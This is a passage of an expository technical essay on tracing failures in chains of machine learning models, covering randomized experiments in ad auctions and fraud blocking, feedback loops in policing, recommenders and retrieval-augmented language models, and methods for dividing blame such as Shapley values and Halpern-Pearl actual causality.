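Overall, people clicked the second ad more often when it appeared below a strong top ad, but within each of the two groups on the right, they clicked it less often. This is probably because people who are shopping click more on every ad, which hides the harm that a strong top ad does to the one below. Other hidden causes could reverse the conclusion again, and engineers can't split the data by a cause they don't know about.

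Bottou and colleagues drew the system as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects:

- The user's intention leads to a query.
- The query and the stock of ads determine the eligible ads and their bids.
- Models compute scores from the query and the ads. The scores include click estimates and reserves, which are the minimum scores an ad needs for a given position.
- The ads, bids and scores determine the page layout and the price of each click.
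- The layout and the user's intention determine the clicks.
- The clicks and prices determine the revenue.

Bing's engineers had designed most of these steps, but not the one from layout to clicks. Rerunning the log with a different model would therefore show which ads would have appeared, but not which ones people would have clicked.

Their solution was to add small random changes to live decisions. On some of Bing's traffic, they multiplied the reserves for the prominent positions above the search results by a random number *m*. It averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. Because *m* was random, no hidden cause could link it to the user's intention. They collected 22 million result pages over five weeks and then estimated the clicks per page under a different setting as

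(1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ × *p*\*(*m*ᵢ)/*p*(*m*ᵢ).

Here *n* is the number of pages, *y*ᵢ is the number of clicks on page *i*, *p* is the probability density from which they drew *m*, and *p*\* is the density under the setting they wanted to know about. Pages that would have been more common under that setting count for more.

As a simplified example, suppose Bing used a low reserve on half its pages, which averaged 0.30 clicks each, and a high reserve on the other half, which averaged 0.20. To estimate clicks per page if 90% of pages used the low reserve, we weight the low-reserve pages by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the high-reserve pages by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is ½(1.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.29.

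The method works only for settings that the random changes have covered. If the log contains few pages like those the new setting would produce, a handful of them get enormous weights and dominate the estimate. Bottou and colleagues discarded the pages with the most extreme weights and calculated how far this could have shifted the estimate. If that range is wide, the engineers need more varied random changes, and collecting more of the same data won't help much.

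In the causal graph, users see the layout but not the scores, so two values of *m* that produce the same layout must lead to the same clicks. Weighting pages in the same log by the probability of their layout, rather than of the exact value of *m*, gave accurate estimates for a much wider range of reserves.

They checked the method on live traffic by cutting the reserves by about 18% on a separate group of pages. The results closely matched the estimates from the randomized group. The randomization itself slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. Engineers could also reuse the log for other questions, such as what would happen if reserves depended on the query.

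### Advertisers who change their bids

These estimates assume that the outcome of one page doesn't affect any other, which Bottou and colleagues call an isolation assumption. This is reasonable over an afternoon but wrong over months, because users who see many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them, and advertisers who pay more per click change their bids. The estimates therefore leave out this hidden feedback loop.

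To include the advertisers, the analysis assumes that each has already settled on the bid that suits it best. Suppose raising a bid by one cent would bring an advertiser three more clicks a day and add $6 to its daily bill. If the advertiser leaves its bid unchanged, a click must be worth about $2 to it. In general, the value of a click is the extra cost of a slightly higher bid divided by the extra clicks it brings.

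Bing can't randomize bids to measure these quantities, because advertisers expect to pay according to the bids they placed. But the auction ranks ads by bid times estimated click rate, so randomizing the click estimates has the same effect on which ads appear. Once the engineers know the values, they can calculate how each advertiser would adjust its bid *b*ₐ after a small change in a setting θ. The full effect on an outcome *Y*, such as revenue, is

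d*Y*/dθ = ∂*Y*/∂θ + Σ (∂*Y*/∂*b*ₐ)(d*b*ₐ/dθ).

The first term is the effect with bids held fixed, and the sum adds the effects of all the changed bids. If revenue falls after an update, an engineer could in principle use this to separate the new model's direct effect from the effect of advertisers' responses.

This part of the work is much less well established than the reserve experiment. It covers only small changes and only advertisers whose ads appear often enough to measure, and it ignores firms that might start bidding. Bottou and colleagues report no live test of it and say they had not fully carried out the program. They also recommend tracking other signs of trouble, such as human ratings of ad relevance.

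### Releasing blocked payments at random

The direct loop is especially clear in fraud models. When a model blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the payment was honest, so the model can't learn from its false alarms. The kinds of fraud it is good at blocking also disappear from its new training data.

In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat described a feedback loop at the payments company Stripe. Stripe trained a fraud model on most of a year's payments and began blocking those with high scores. A year later, it trained a new model with the same features and algorithm, and the new model was much worse. By blocking fraud, the old model had removed much of it from the new model's training data, so searching the new model for a bug would not have revealed the cause. Manapat said that changes in fraudsters' methods didn't explain such a large drop.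 In the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, Manapat wrote that a new model trained this way will be biased toward the fraud that the old one missed.

The remedy is to let a few blocked payments through at random. Suppose a company's model flags 100,000 payments in a month. The company releases 1% of them, or 1,000, and waits to see whether the cardholders dispute them. If 300 prove legitimate, then about 30,000 of all the flagged payments were legitimate, with a likely range of roughly 27,000 to 33,000 because of sampling error. The company can now estimate how often its model's flags are wrong, but it still can't tell which of the other 99,000 payments it blocked by mistake.

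It is quite plausible that a large share of blocked payments are legitimate. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at around 1 in 1,000 payments and says that Stripe's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. In a million payments, that would be about 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongly blocked legitimate payments. Even if the system caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

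Stripe first applied the remedy by releasing 5% of the payments its model would have blocked. Each released payment counted 20 times in training and evaluation because it stood for 20 similar ones. Later, Stripe released more payments with scores near the blocking threshold, where the model was least certain, and very few with the highest scores. This saves money but makes the estimates less stable. If the company releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each counts 10,000 times, and Manapat showed estimates that jumped as single payments entered or left the 90-day window. He also warned that a fraudster may try the same card ten times, so the company should release or block the whole session together. He credited the idea to a paper on advertising from Microsoft and Facebook, almost certainly the one by Bottou and colleagues.

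This practice costs money because the company lets through payments it believes are fraudulent. In the example, the 700 frauds that go through would cost $56,000 at an average of $80 each. Manapat suggested treating this cost as a budget, such as $10,000 a month. Tax and colleagues describe the practice as common in e-commerce and also stress its "high cost". When a cardholder disputes a payment, the shop normally loses the money, so a payments company that released fraud on purpose would be experimenting at the shops' expense unless it reimbursed them. Insurers face a similar choice, because they can confidently establish fraud only in claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes a trade-off between investigating the most suspicious claims and investigating those that would teach the insurer the most.

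eBay has tried to avoid the cost. In November, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud model on 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments without them. For the blocked ones, a language model wrote a scoring rule that rewards the fraud model for blocking payments that a newer risk model considers dangerous. When the researchers set the models to catch 80% of fraud by value, 55.2% of the value that the new model blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50.4% for a model trained only on approved payments.

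This is a useful gain, but I doubt that it breaks the loop. The newer risk model presumably wasn't trained on the outcomes of blocked payments either, so it may repeat the same false alarms. The test can't show whether it does, because measuring precision requires known outcomes and blocked payments have none. Releasing even a small random sample of these payments would show whether the rule classifies them correctly.

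### A patrol model that always returns to the same area

Police patrols can produce a more extreme version of this loop. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, who then find crime mainly where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of colored balls. Red balls stand for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that color to the urn.

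If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level, and the starting numbers determine how likely each level is. With one ball of each color at the start, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the share can settle far from the 50% that would match the equal crime rates.

Ensign and colleagues proved that if the rates differ even slightly, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. Suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gets more visits as well as more crimes per visit, so its expected share of new balls is 121/221, or 54.8%. This raises its share of patrols further, and the process repeats.

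They also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, starting with 609 and 379 balls to match past police records. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved toward 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Crimes that residents report reduce this effect because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. When reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, the equations give the first area about 60% of patrols in the long run, much closer to 56.7% but still too high.

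The correction resembles Bottou and colleagues' weights. If officers spend 90% of their time in area A and 10% in area B, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Equal crime rates then produce equal numbers of records. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, discarding records this way brought predictions back to around the correct rates, although they remained noisy. The department only has to change the records it feeds into the software.

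The proof shows what must happen in the urn model. No police force took part in the study, and Ensign and colleagues assume that officers and residents record crime in proportion to its true rate. They note that real crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, in which case the correction might not work. A city's patrol records could therefore show a runaway loop, a milder one, or a bias that predates the software.

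### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

Recommendation systems learn from people's choices, which depend partly on what the systems showed them. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes, adding ten new items at every step. They compared four ordinary types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew each user's tastes. They averaged every result over ten communities.

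The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. In one set of runs, they trained each recommender once, after 50 steps. Similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the difference soon faded. In another set, they retrained the recommenders at every step after the tenth. Users then became more alike than their tastes justified under all four ordinary systems, with no matching gain in how much they valued their choices. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbor's.

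Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used Amazon purchase data and found that the loop made each person's purchases more varied but reduced variety across the whole population, as demand moved to a few popular items. For example, if one customer who buys only gardening books and another who buys only crime novels both switch to the same mixture of bestsellers, each buys a wider range, but together they buy fewer different things. In both studies, some recommenders made people more alike, but the findings differ on what happens to each person's own range.

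Tests on live platforms have confirmed, more narrowly, that the old model affects how well a new one appears to work. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes tests at the games platform Roblox. In each of two phases, a new design for thumbnail images showed no significant benefit in tests before launch but a positive effect afterwards. Changes to the ranking formula also had larger effects after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao argue that a new system looks worse than it is during a small test because most users, creators and training data still follow the old one.

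They give no effect sizes, and in the thumbnail case part of the gain may have come from creators who redesigned their images. So the evidence suggests that loops distort tests, but it doesn't show by how much, or whether users become more alike. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) analyzes a related problem called symbiosis bias, in which two recommenders being tested learn from each other's data. Training each version only on its own users' data would prevent this, but Zheng and Zhao warn that it can be too expensive at scale. A cheaper check is to raise the new version's share of traffic to 50% and see whether its measured effect grows.

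Waiting to test a new algorithm may also help. In *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, a theoretical paper from Yelp, Ma (2024) argues that a new algorithm gradually changes which users stay. Tests during this transition give biased estimates of long-term performance, yet companies often run them soon after a launch.

### Language models that read their own articles

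Language models now produce much of the text that later models learn from. Researchers have shown that repeatedly training a model on its own output makes its text less varied and eventually worse, which they call model collapse. One cause is that a sample of a model's output can miss some possibilities by chance. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is a 16% chance that you never roll a 2. If that happens, a new die based on those rolls would have no 2, and neither would any later die based on its rolls.

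The experiments and theory mostly concern a line of models, each learning from the one before. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) objects that thousands of real models learn from and add to shared pools of text. It cites an estimate that AI text became about four times as common among top-ranked search results between 2023 and 2025. This shows that the conditions for a loop exist, but not that a loop has made current models worse. A shared pool would also make blame very hard to assign, since most web pages don't record which model, if any, wrote them.

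A loop can form without retraining, because many AI systems search the web and put the pages they find into the model's context, the text it reads before answering. Druck and Smith (2026) tested this in *RAG Collapse*, running 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one design, a model answered a question ten times using real web pages. They then had it turn one answer into an article, replaced one of the web pages with that article, and repeated the process. When they asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, the ten answers named different people at first, but after five rounds all ten named exactly the same ones.

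Across all designs, 79.6% of simulations ended with essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% to 89%. The answers didn't collapse when the researchers added no model-written articles. The models also cited their own articles more often than other sources of similar quality, which helps explain why a single article could start the collapse.

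Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, have not shown that this collapse happens on the live web. Most of their experimental designs guaranteed that the model would read its own articles. In the most realistic one, those articles competed with the original pages in a search, but nobody else published anything new during the experiment. New human writing might slow or prevent the collapse.

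The nine repeats of the Twitch question ended with different lists of streamers, much as urns with equal crime rates settle at different levels. An investigator would need the articles from earlier rounds to explain why a particular streamer disappeared from the list, because the final answer may agree with every source the model can still find.

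## Fixing components and dividing blame by formula, 2004–2022

When engineers still have a chain's inputs and its models, they can correct one component, run the rest again and see whether the harm disappears. In 2017, Nushi and colleagues did this with the captioning system that described a blender on top of a cake. Because corrections can overlap, as they did for the sixty suspended sellers, these experiments don't produce shares of blame that add up. People who want such shares use formulas, most often the Shapley value from game theory. Computer scientists have also tried to define exactly when one event causes another, and how responsible it is when other events would have had the same effect.

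### Correcting a captioning system by hand

Nushi and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the system's captions. Most raters found the caption satisfactory for 57.8% of the photographs. Other workers then simulated a better version of each component:

- For the object detector, they added missing objects and activities to its word list and removed wrong ones.
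- For the language model, they struck out sentences that were badly written or made no sense, such as one about a cat playing a video game. They didn't see the photograph, because the language model doesn't see it either.
- For the ranking model, they looked at the photograph and the system's ten best captions and picked the ones that fitted.

After each correction, the researchers ran the remaining components on the corrected output and had people rate the new captions.

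| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Object detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Ranking model | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Correcting each of the three components alone improved the system by 18%, 3% and 27% relative to the starting 57.8%. The system's designers had assumed that a better detector would help more than a better ranking model. The exercise cost $1,850, including $900 to correct the language model, which helped least.

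In the seller example, the single fixes added up to far more than the total. Here they add up to 27.5 points, slightly less than the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so some captions must have needed more than one correction. The ranking model can only choose among the sentences it receives, and for 19.2% of the photographs most workers said that none of the ten fitted. Perfect ranking alone could therefore satisfy people at most about 81% of the time. Correcting everything got past that limit because better word lists and cleaner sentences gave the ranking model good options. Either of two fixes may also have been enough for some captions, since captions that needed both would offset these in the total.

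The blender caption was probably a case of overlap. The detector had given "blender" a score of only 0.57. Removing the word from the list would probably have prevented the caption, and a ranking model more sensitive to low scores might have prevented it too.

Some correct fixes made captions worse, as in the teddy-bear case. When workers corrected only the activities in the word lists, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%, because the language model often couldn't build a sensible sentence from the right words and wrote things like "A woman holding an office". Correcting only the objects gave 69.1%, but correcting the activities as well lowered this to 68.0%. Each drop amounts to about ten captions in a thousand, so both could be noise, but individual captions clearly got worse. This happened without any retraining of the later models, unlike the self-defeating improvements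 that Wu and colleagues studied.

The ranking model comes last, so a person who corrects it chooses the final caption and can avoid many of the mistakes that the detector and the language model made earlier. This makes ranking a good place to intervene, but the large gain from correcting it doesn't show that the ranking model made the most mistakes. The human corrections are also close to perfect, and it may not be possible to build a ranking model that chooses as well as people do. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the corrections to simulate a more realistic improvement.

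Their method needs components whose inputs and outputs people can read, such as word lists and sentences. A worker can't correct an embedding by looking at it. The method also assumes that the chain has no feedback loops.

### Clearing a suspect with new runs

Sometimes the cause lies outside the models. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) describes a tool that searches all of a pipeline's settings, including its data, learning methods and software versions. In the paper's example, a run fails if it scores below 0.6. The log holds two successful runs, both with version 1.0 of a software library, and one failed run that used the gradient boosting method with version 2.0.

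Because gradient boosting, the most obvious possible cause, has run only with the new library version, the tool tries it on a second dataset with each version. Gradient boosting scores 0.2 with version 2.0 and 0.7 with version 1.0, so the method isn't the problem. Two other methods then fail with version 2.0, and the tool reports the library version as the cause.

Lourenço and colleagues call a cause definitive if every run that includes it fails, whatever previously tried values the other settings take. With two datasets and three methods, six runs could use version 2.0, and the example includes four of them. The conclusion is very likely right, but meeting the definition would require the other two runs. In a pipeline with dozens of settings, engineers can't try every combination, so the tool samples runs until its budget runs out.

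### Dividing the sixty suspensions

For *n* components, the Shapley value gives component *i* its average contribution over all the orders of fixing:

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)].

The sum runs over all *n*! orders, *P* is the set of components that engineers fix before *i* in a given order, and *v*(*P*) is the number of suspensions that fixing *P* removes. The seller example has three components, so there are six orders. In the order B, A, C, fixing B removes 40 suspensions, fixing A as well brings the total to 55, and fixing C brings it to 60. This order credits B with 40, A with 15 and C with 5.

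| Order of fixing | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 15 | 40 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Average | 24.2 | 14.2 | 21.7 |

The exact averages are 145/6, 85/6 and 130/6, which sum to 60.

We can get the same shares by counting sellers. For the 35 sellers whom any one fix would have saved, the formula gives each component a third, or 11.7. It splits the 10 whom fixing either A or C would have saved into 5 each, and the 5 whom fixing either A or B would have saved into 2.5 each. Each remaining seller counts toward the only component whose fix would have saved them, which adds 5 to A. A's share is therefore 11.7 + 5 + 2.5 + 5, or 24.2. The formula divides the overlapping sellers equally by rule, so the split tells us nothing new about them.

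There is a serious argument for an equal split. The Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, two components that always contribute the same get the same share, and a component's share depends only on what it adds to each group of others and never falls when those additions rise.

It also takes a lot of runs. Three components have 8 combinations of fixes, including no fixes, while ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Dividing the 29.1 points in the captioning experiment would require results for each pair of corrections as well as for each one alone.

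### Passing shares back from a bank to a credit bureau

Most people who use Shapley values in machine learning apply them to the features of a single prediction. The "players" are then features such as an applicant's income and age, and the total to be divided is the difference between the predictions for the applicant and for a reference case, called the baseline. The method leaves a feature out by replacing the applicant's value with the baseline's.

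In a chain of models, a bank may find that an applicant's credit score mattered most, but that score is the output of another firm's model. Explaining the whole chain normally requires access to every model, and firms keep theirs secret. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proposes that each firm explain its own model and pass the result along.

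In an invented example, a bank predicts that an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying a loan, compared with 80% for the baseline applicant. The bank has to explain the difference of 20 percentage points.

1. The bank divides the drop among its own model's inputs. It assigns 12 points to the credit score, 5 to the fraud score and 3 to income.
2. It tells the credit bureau that the credit score accounts for 12 points.
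3. The applicant's credit score is 640 and the baseline's is 700. The bureau divides this gap of 60 among its own inputs and assigns 45 to late payments and 15 to a short credit history.
4. Each point of credit score stands for 12/60, or 0.2, percentage points of the bank's drop. Late payments therefore account for 9 percentage points and the short history for 3.
5. The fraud-score firm does the same with its 5 points and assigns 4 to a recent change of address and 1 to a new phone number.

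The bank can now tell the applicant that the drop came from late payments (9), the change of address (4), the short history (3), income (3) and the phone number (1). These still add up to 20. The firms have not shown each other their models, though they have to cooperate and use the same baselines.

Chen and colleagues tested this on real applications for home-equity loans, with simulated models for the bank and the two scoring firms. Analyzing the bank's model alone showed only that the fraud and credit scores were very important. Passing the shares back through the scoring firms' models showed that the fraud score depended heavily on how long ago the applicant had opened their oldest account, and the credit score on the time since their last missed payment. To check the method, they set the features with the largest shares to average values and measured how far the predictions moved. It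 did about as well as the best methods that need access to every model, and it was far faster.

The shares are exact Shapley values when every model in the chain is linear, and approximations otherwise. Because of step 4, the method can miss features whose effects cancel out. If a long credit history raises the score by 30 and late payments lower it by 30, the score equals the baseline's, so the bank assigns the score a share of zero and has nothing to pass back to the bureau. Both features then get a share of zero for that baseline. Averaging over many baselines reduces this problem. Chen and colleagues recommend their method mainly for debugging and for finding questions worth investigating. For high-stakes decisions, they say exact methods or models that people can understand directly may be more appropriate, where feasible.

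### Large shares for correct inputs

In the loan example, late payments get the largest share. Suppose the applicant did pay late, but the change of address belongs to somebody else with the same name. That error accounts for 4 of the 20 points, so an investigator who starts with the largest share will first check a payment record that is correct. A feature gets a large share because the model relies on it and its value is unusual, neither of which is a fault.

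This objection doesn't apply to the division of the sixty suspensions, because the players in that division were fixes. If a component already works properly, fixing it changes nothing, so its share of the blame is zero. But this requires specifying what "working properly" means for each component, which people often can't do for a learned model.

The choice of baseline also changes the answer. Chen and colleagues explain a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. Compared with the general population, his age and sex matter a great deal. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer matters, his age matters less, and his physical activity matters much more. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage because different baselines help answer different questions, and an epidemiologist would rarely compare a man of 74 with people in their twenties. This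 is reasonable as long as everyone can see which baseline the analyst chose. In a dispute, a bank and a credit bureau would each have a reason to prefer a different baseline.

A badly chosen baseline can also hide an input's contribution. In another of their tests, a model classified pictures of dark objects, such as a black horse. With an all-black picture as the baseline, the horse's pixels got almost no credit because they hardly differed from it. A baseline of 1,000 random pictures corrected this.

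Other critics see a more basic problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values don't match what people want from an explanation, and advises against using them except in narrow settings where they have a clear meaning. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that they can give a share of zero to a feature that matters to a prediction, while giving a nonzero share to one that doesn't. A feature matters here if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction.

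An invented rule shows half of this. Suppose a marketplace suspends any seller whose fraud score is high or whose sales have dropped. Half the sellers have a high score and, independently, half have had a drop in sales, so the rule suspends 75% of them. One suspended seller has a high score and steady sales. If we learn the score first, the chance of suspension rises from 75% to 100%, and the steady sales then add nothing. If we learn about the sales first, the chance falls to 50%, and the score then raises it to 100%. Averaging the two orders gives +37.5 points for the high score and −12.5 for the steady sales. But the sales made no difference to this seller, because the high score guaranteed the suspension by itself.

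The −12.5 correctly reflects that steady sales protect sellers in general, but somebody investigating this suspension wants to know about this seller. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature that doesn't matter can outrank one that does, which is worse than what happens in this example, and warns that people may then look for the cause in the wrong place. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests this happens because any group of players can form in game theory, but some groups of features shouldn't count when measuring importance.

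### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Philosophers and lawyers have long used a simpler test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened *but for* the act. Correcting one component and rerunning the chain applies this test. The test has two well-known problems, which Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* using the examples of a forest fire and a broken bottle.

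In one example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match there. Either alone would have started the fire, so removing one would not have prevented it, and neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. In another, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it first, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore doesn't count as a cause under the test either, although it plainly was one.

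Chains of models can fail in the same way. Suppose agent C wrongly suspends a seller at noon, and a separate rule would have suspended the seller at midnight. Engineers who correct C and rerun the day will find the seller still suspended, and may conclude that C did no harm.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting it consider changed circumstances. In their definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

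- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is some setting of other circumstances under which the outcome would not have happened without the event. With the event, the outcome still happens under that setting, even if we make only some of the changes, and even if we hold any steps between the event and the outcome as they actually were.
- The event includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing isn't a cause of the fire if dropping the match is.

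Agent C meets these conditions because the suspension depends on C if we suppose that the midnight rule never acts. The midnight rule doesn't meet them because, if we suppose that C never acts, the rule must still produce a suspension while we hold fixed the fact that it never issued one, which is impossible. This distinction requires the analyst's model to record which system issued the suspension. If the model records only that both systems would have suspended the seller, both count as causes.

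Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause alone would change the outcome. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any of the six voters could have changed the result by switching, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote could decide the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6.

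These degrees are not shares, so they needn't add up to 1. For 35 of the sellers in the example, fixing any one component would have prevented the suspension, so all three components have degree 1 in each of those cases. Adding up each component's degrees over all sixty sellers gives 55 for A, 40 for B and 50 for C, the same as the results of fixing each one alone.

The degree does capture a difference that the Shapley value leaves out. If a fire needs both the lightning and the match, each has degree 1. If either is enough, each has degree 1/2. The Shapley value of each is 1/2 in both cases, although preventing one of the two stops the fire only in the first case.

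Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they believed. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which one. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a vendor thought there was a one in five chance that a customer would suspend sellers based on the vendor's fraud score alone, the vendor's degree of blame for such a suspension would be 1/5. The definition can also use the beliefs the vendor ought to have had, which matters if a lawyer argues that the vendor should have known what its customers did.

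Halpern admits that the formula is crude and mentions other versions, such as 1/2ᵏ, or weights for voters who control more votes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the formula doesn't account for how many ways someone can matter. Suppose players 1 and 3 could have prevented an outcome together, and so could players 2 and 3. All three get 1/2, although player 3 is needed either way. The Shapley value gives player 3 two thirds and the others one sixth each. Chockler and Halpern had suggested that the Shapley value might improve on their measure.

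Whether something counts as a cause also depends on how the analyst describes the situation. Halpern borrows a case from the legal scholar Richard Wright in which 14 units of waste are enough to cause an injury, and one firm releases 15 units while another releases 13. If the first firm could only have released 15 units or none, the second firm is not a cause, because its waste never makes a difference. If the first firm could have released 4 units, the second firm is a cause, because its 13 would then have been decisive. Halpern thinks the definition's exposure of such choices is a strength, since people can then argue about which description is better. He compares this with a fatal crash by a drunk young driver, which a road engineer may blame on the curve and a politician on the drinking age. This seems right for engineers who want to learn from a failure, but it helps less when two firms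 have to settle who pays, because each can propose a description that favors it.

Under Wright's own test, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the harm. Halpern objects that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient". Legal practice also departs from Halpern's numerical degrees of responsibility. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, American courts may let the owner recover the full $100 from Suzy, whatever her degree of responsibility.

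### When components react to each other

A further difficulty is that a downstream agent often acts on what an upstream agent has just done. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. The later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition makes the bodyguard's choice a cause of the death, because it holds other circumstances at their actual values, and the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine with the poison. But the assassin was watching and would not have poisoned the wine if the antidote had been there.

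Engineers make the same mistake if they correct one agent's message but leave the other agents' recorded replies unchanged. Nushi and colleagues avoided it by running the later components again. Triantafyllou and colleagues address it in their definition, under which an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined case as in reality. In simulated card games, correcting for this and a related problem changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula.

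They also noticed that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is lower for an agent who would have tried again. An assassin who poisons the water once has degree 1. If the same assassin would have made a second attempt after not acting the first time, the degree falls to 1/2, because two actions would have to change for the victim to survive. Similarly, a program that would have repeated a wrongful suspension every night would be less responsible than one that would have tried only once. Their own version avoids this by not counting an agent's own backup actions.

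### Doing better and getting more blame

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compared several rules for dividing the loss when a team does worse than it could have. Under the simplest, each member's blame is the improvement it could have made if it alone had changed. Another, the Banzhaf index, resembles the Shapley value but gives every group of other members equal weight. The paper also proposed a new rule, average participation, which divides what each possible group could have gained equally among the members who can make a difference, then averages over the groups.

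Applied to the sixty suspensions, these rules give quite different amounts:

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fixed alone | 55 | 40 | 50 | 145 |
| Shapley value | 24.2 | 14.2 | 21.7 | 60 |
| Banzhaf index | 21.3 | 11.3 | 18.8 | 51.3 |
| Average participation | 18.9 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 53.6 |

The Banzhaf index assigns too little blame here, but it can also assign too much. If any two of four agents could have prevented a loss by acting together, the index assigns each of the four agents 3/8 of the loss, for a total of 150%. Blaming each agent only for what it could have prevented alone would assign no blame at all.

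The Shapley value always assigns exactly the right total, but it can assign more blame to a component for performing better, which matters a great deal in chains of models. Suppose a flaw in a fraud model causes a chain to get only 60 of 100 decisions right. Repairing the fraud model would make all 100 right, while adjusting the ranking model alone to compensate for the flaw would make at most 70 right. Of the 40 lost decisions, the Shapley value assigns 35 to the fraud model and 5 to the ranking model.

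The ranking team then makes the adjustment, and the chain gets 70 decisions right. But once the ranking model compensates for the flaw, repairing the fraud model alone no longer helps, and only changing both models would correct the remaining 30. The Shapley value therefore assigns 15 to each, which triples the ranking team's share of the blame even though its adjustment improved the results.

No adjustment to the formula can remove this problem entirely. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule can assign the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to those who make no difference, and never blame anyone more for doing better. Average participation does not always assign the whole loss, and it guarantees only a weaker form of the last condition. In the seller example, it leaves 6.4 of the 60 suspensions unassigned. An engineer may not mind this gap, but it matters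 for compensation, because somebody has to compensate those sellers too.

Their work also deals with incomplete records, which leave investigators with only an estimate of how an agent behaves. A formula that treats the estimate as exact typically overblames some agents, and the error grows with the uncertainty. To avoid this, investigators can calculate an agent's blame under every plausible version of its behavior and assign the lowest figure. This protects the innocent, but the less the investigators know, the less blame they can assign to anyone.

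None of these shares shows which components to repair. In the chain with the adjusted ranking model, each component is assigned 15 of the 30 lost decisions, yet repairing either one alone gains nothing. In the seller example, B's share of 14.2 doesn't show that fixing B is pointless once A works. Engineers can see what to repair from the table of fixes, which they need anyway to calculate a Shapley value.

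## Fairness audits, 2017–2026: unfair results from fair components

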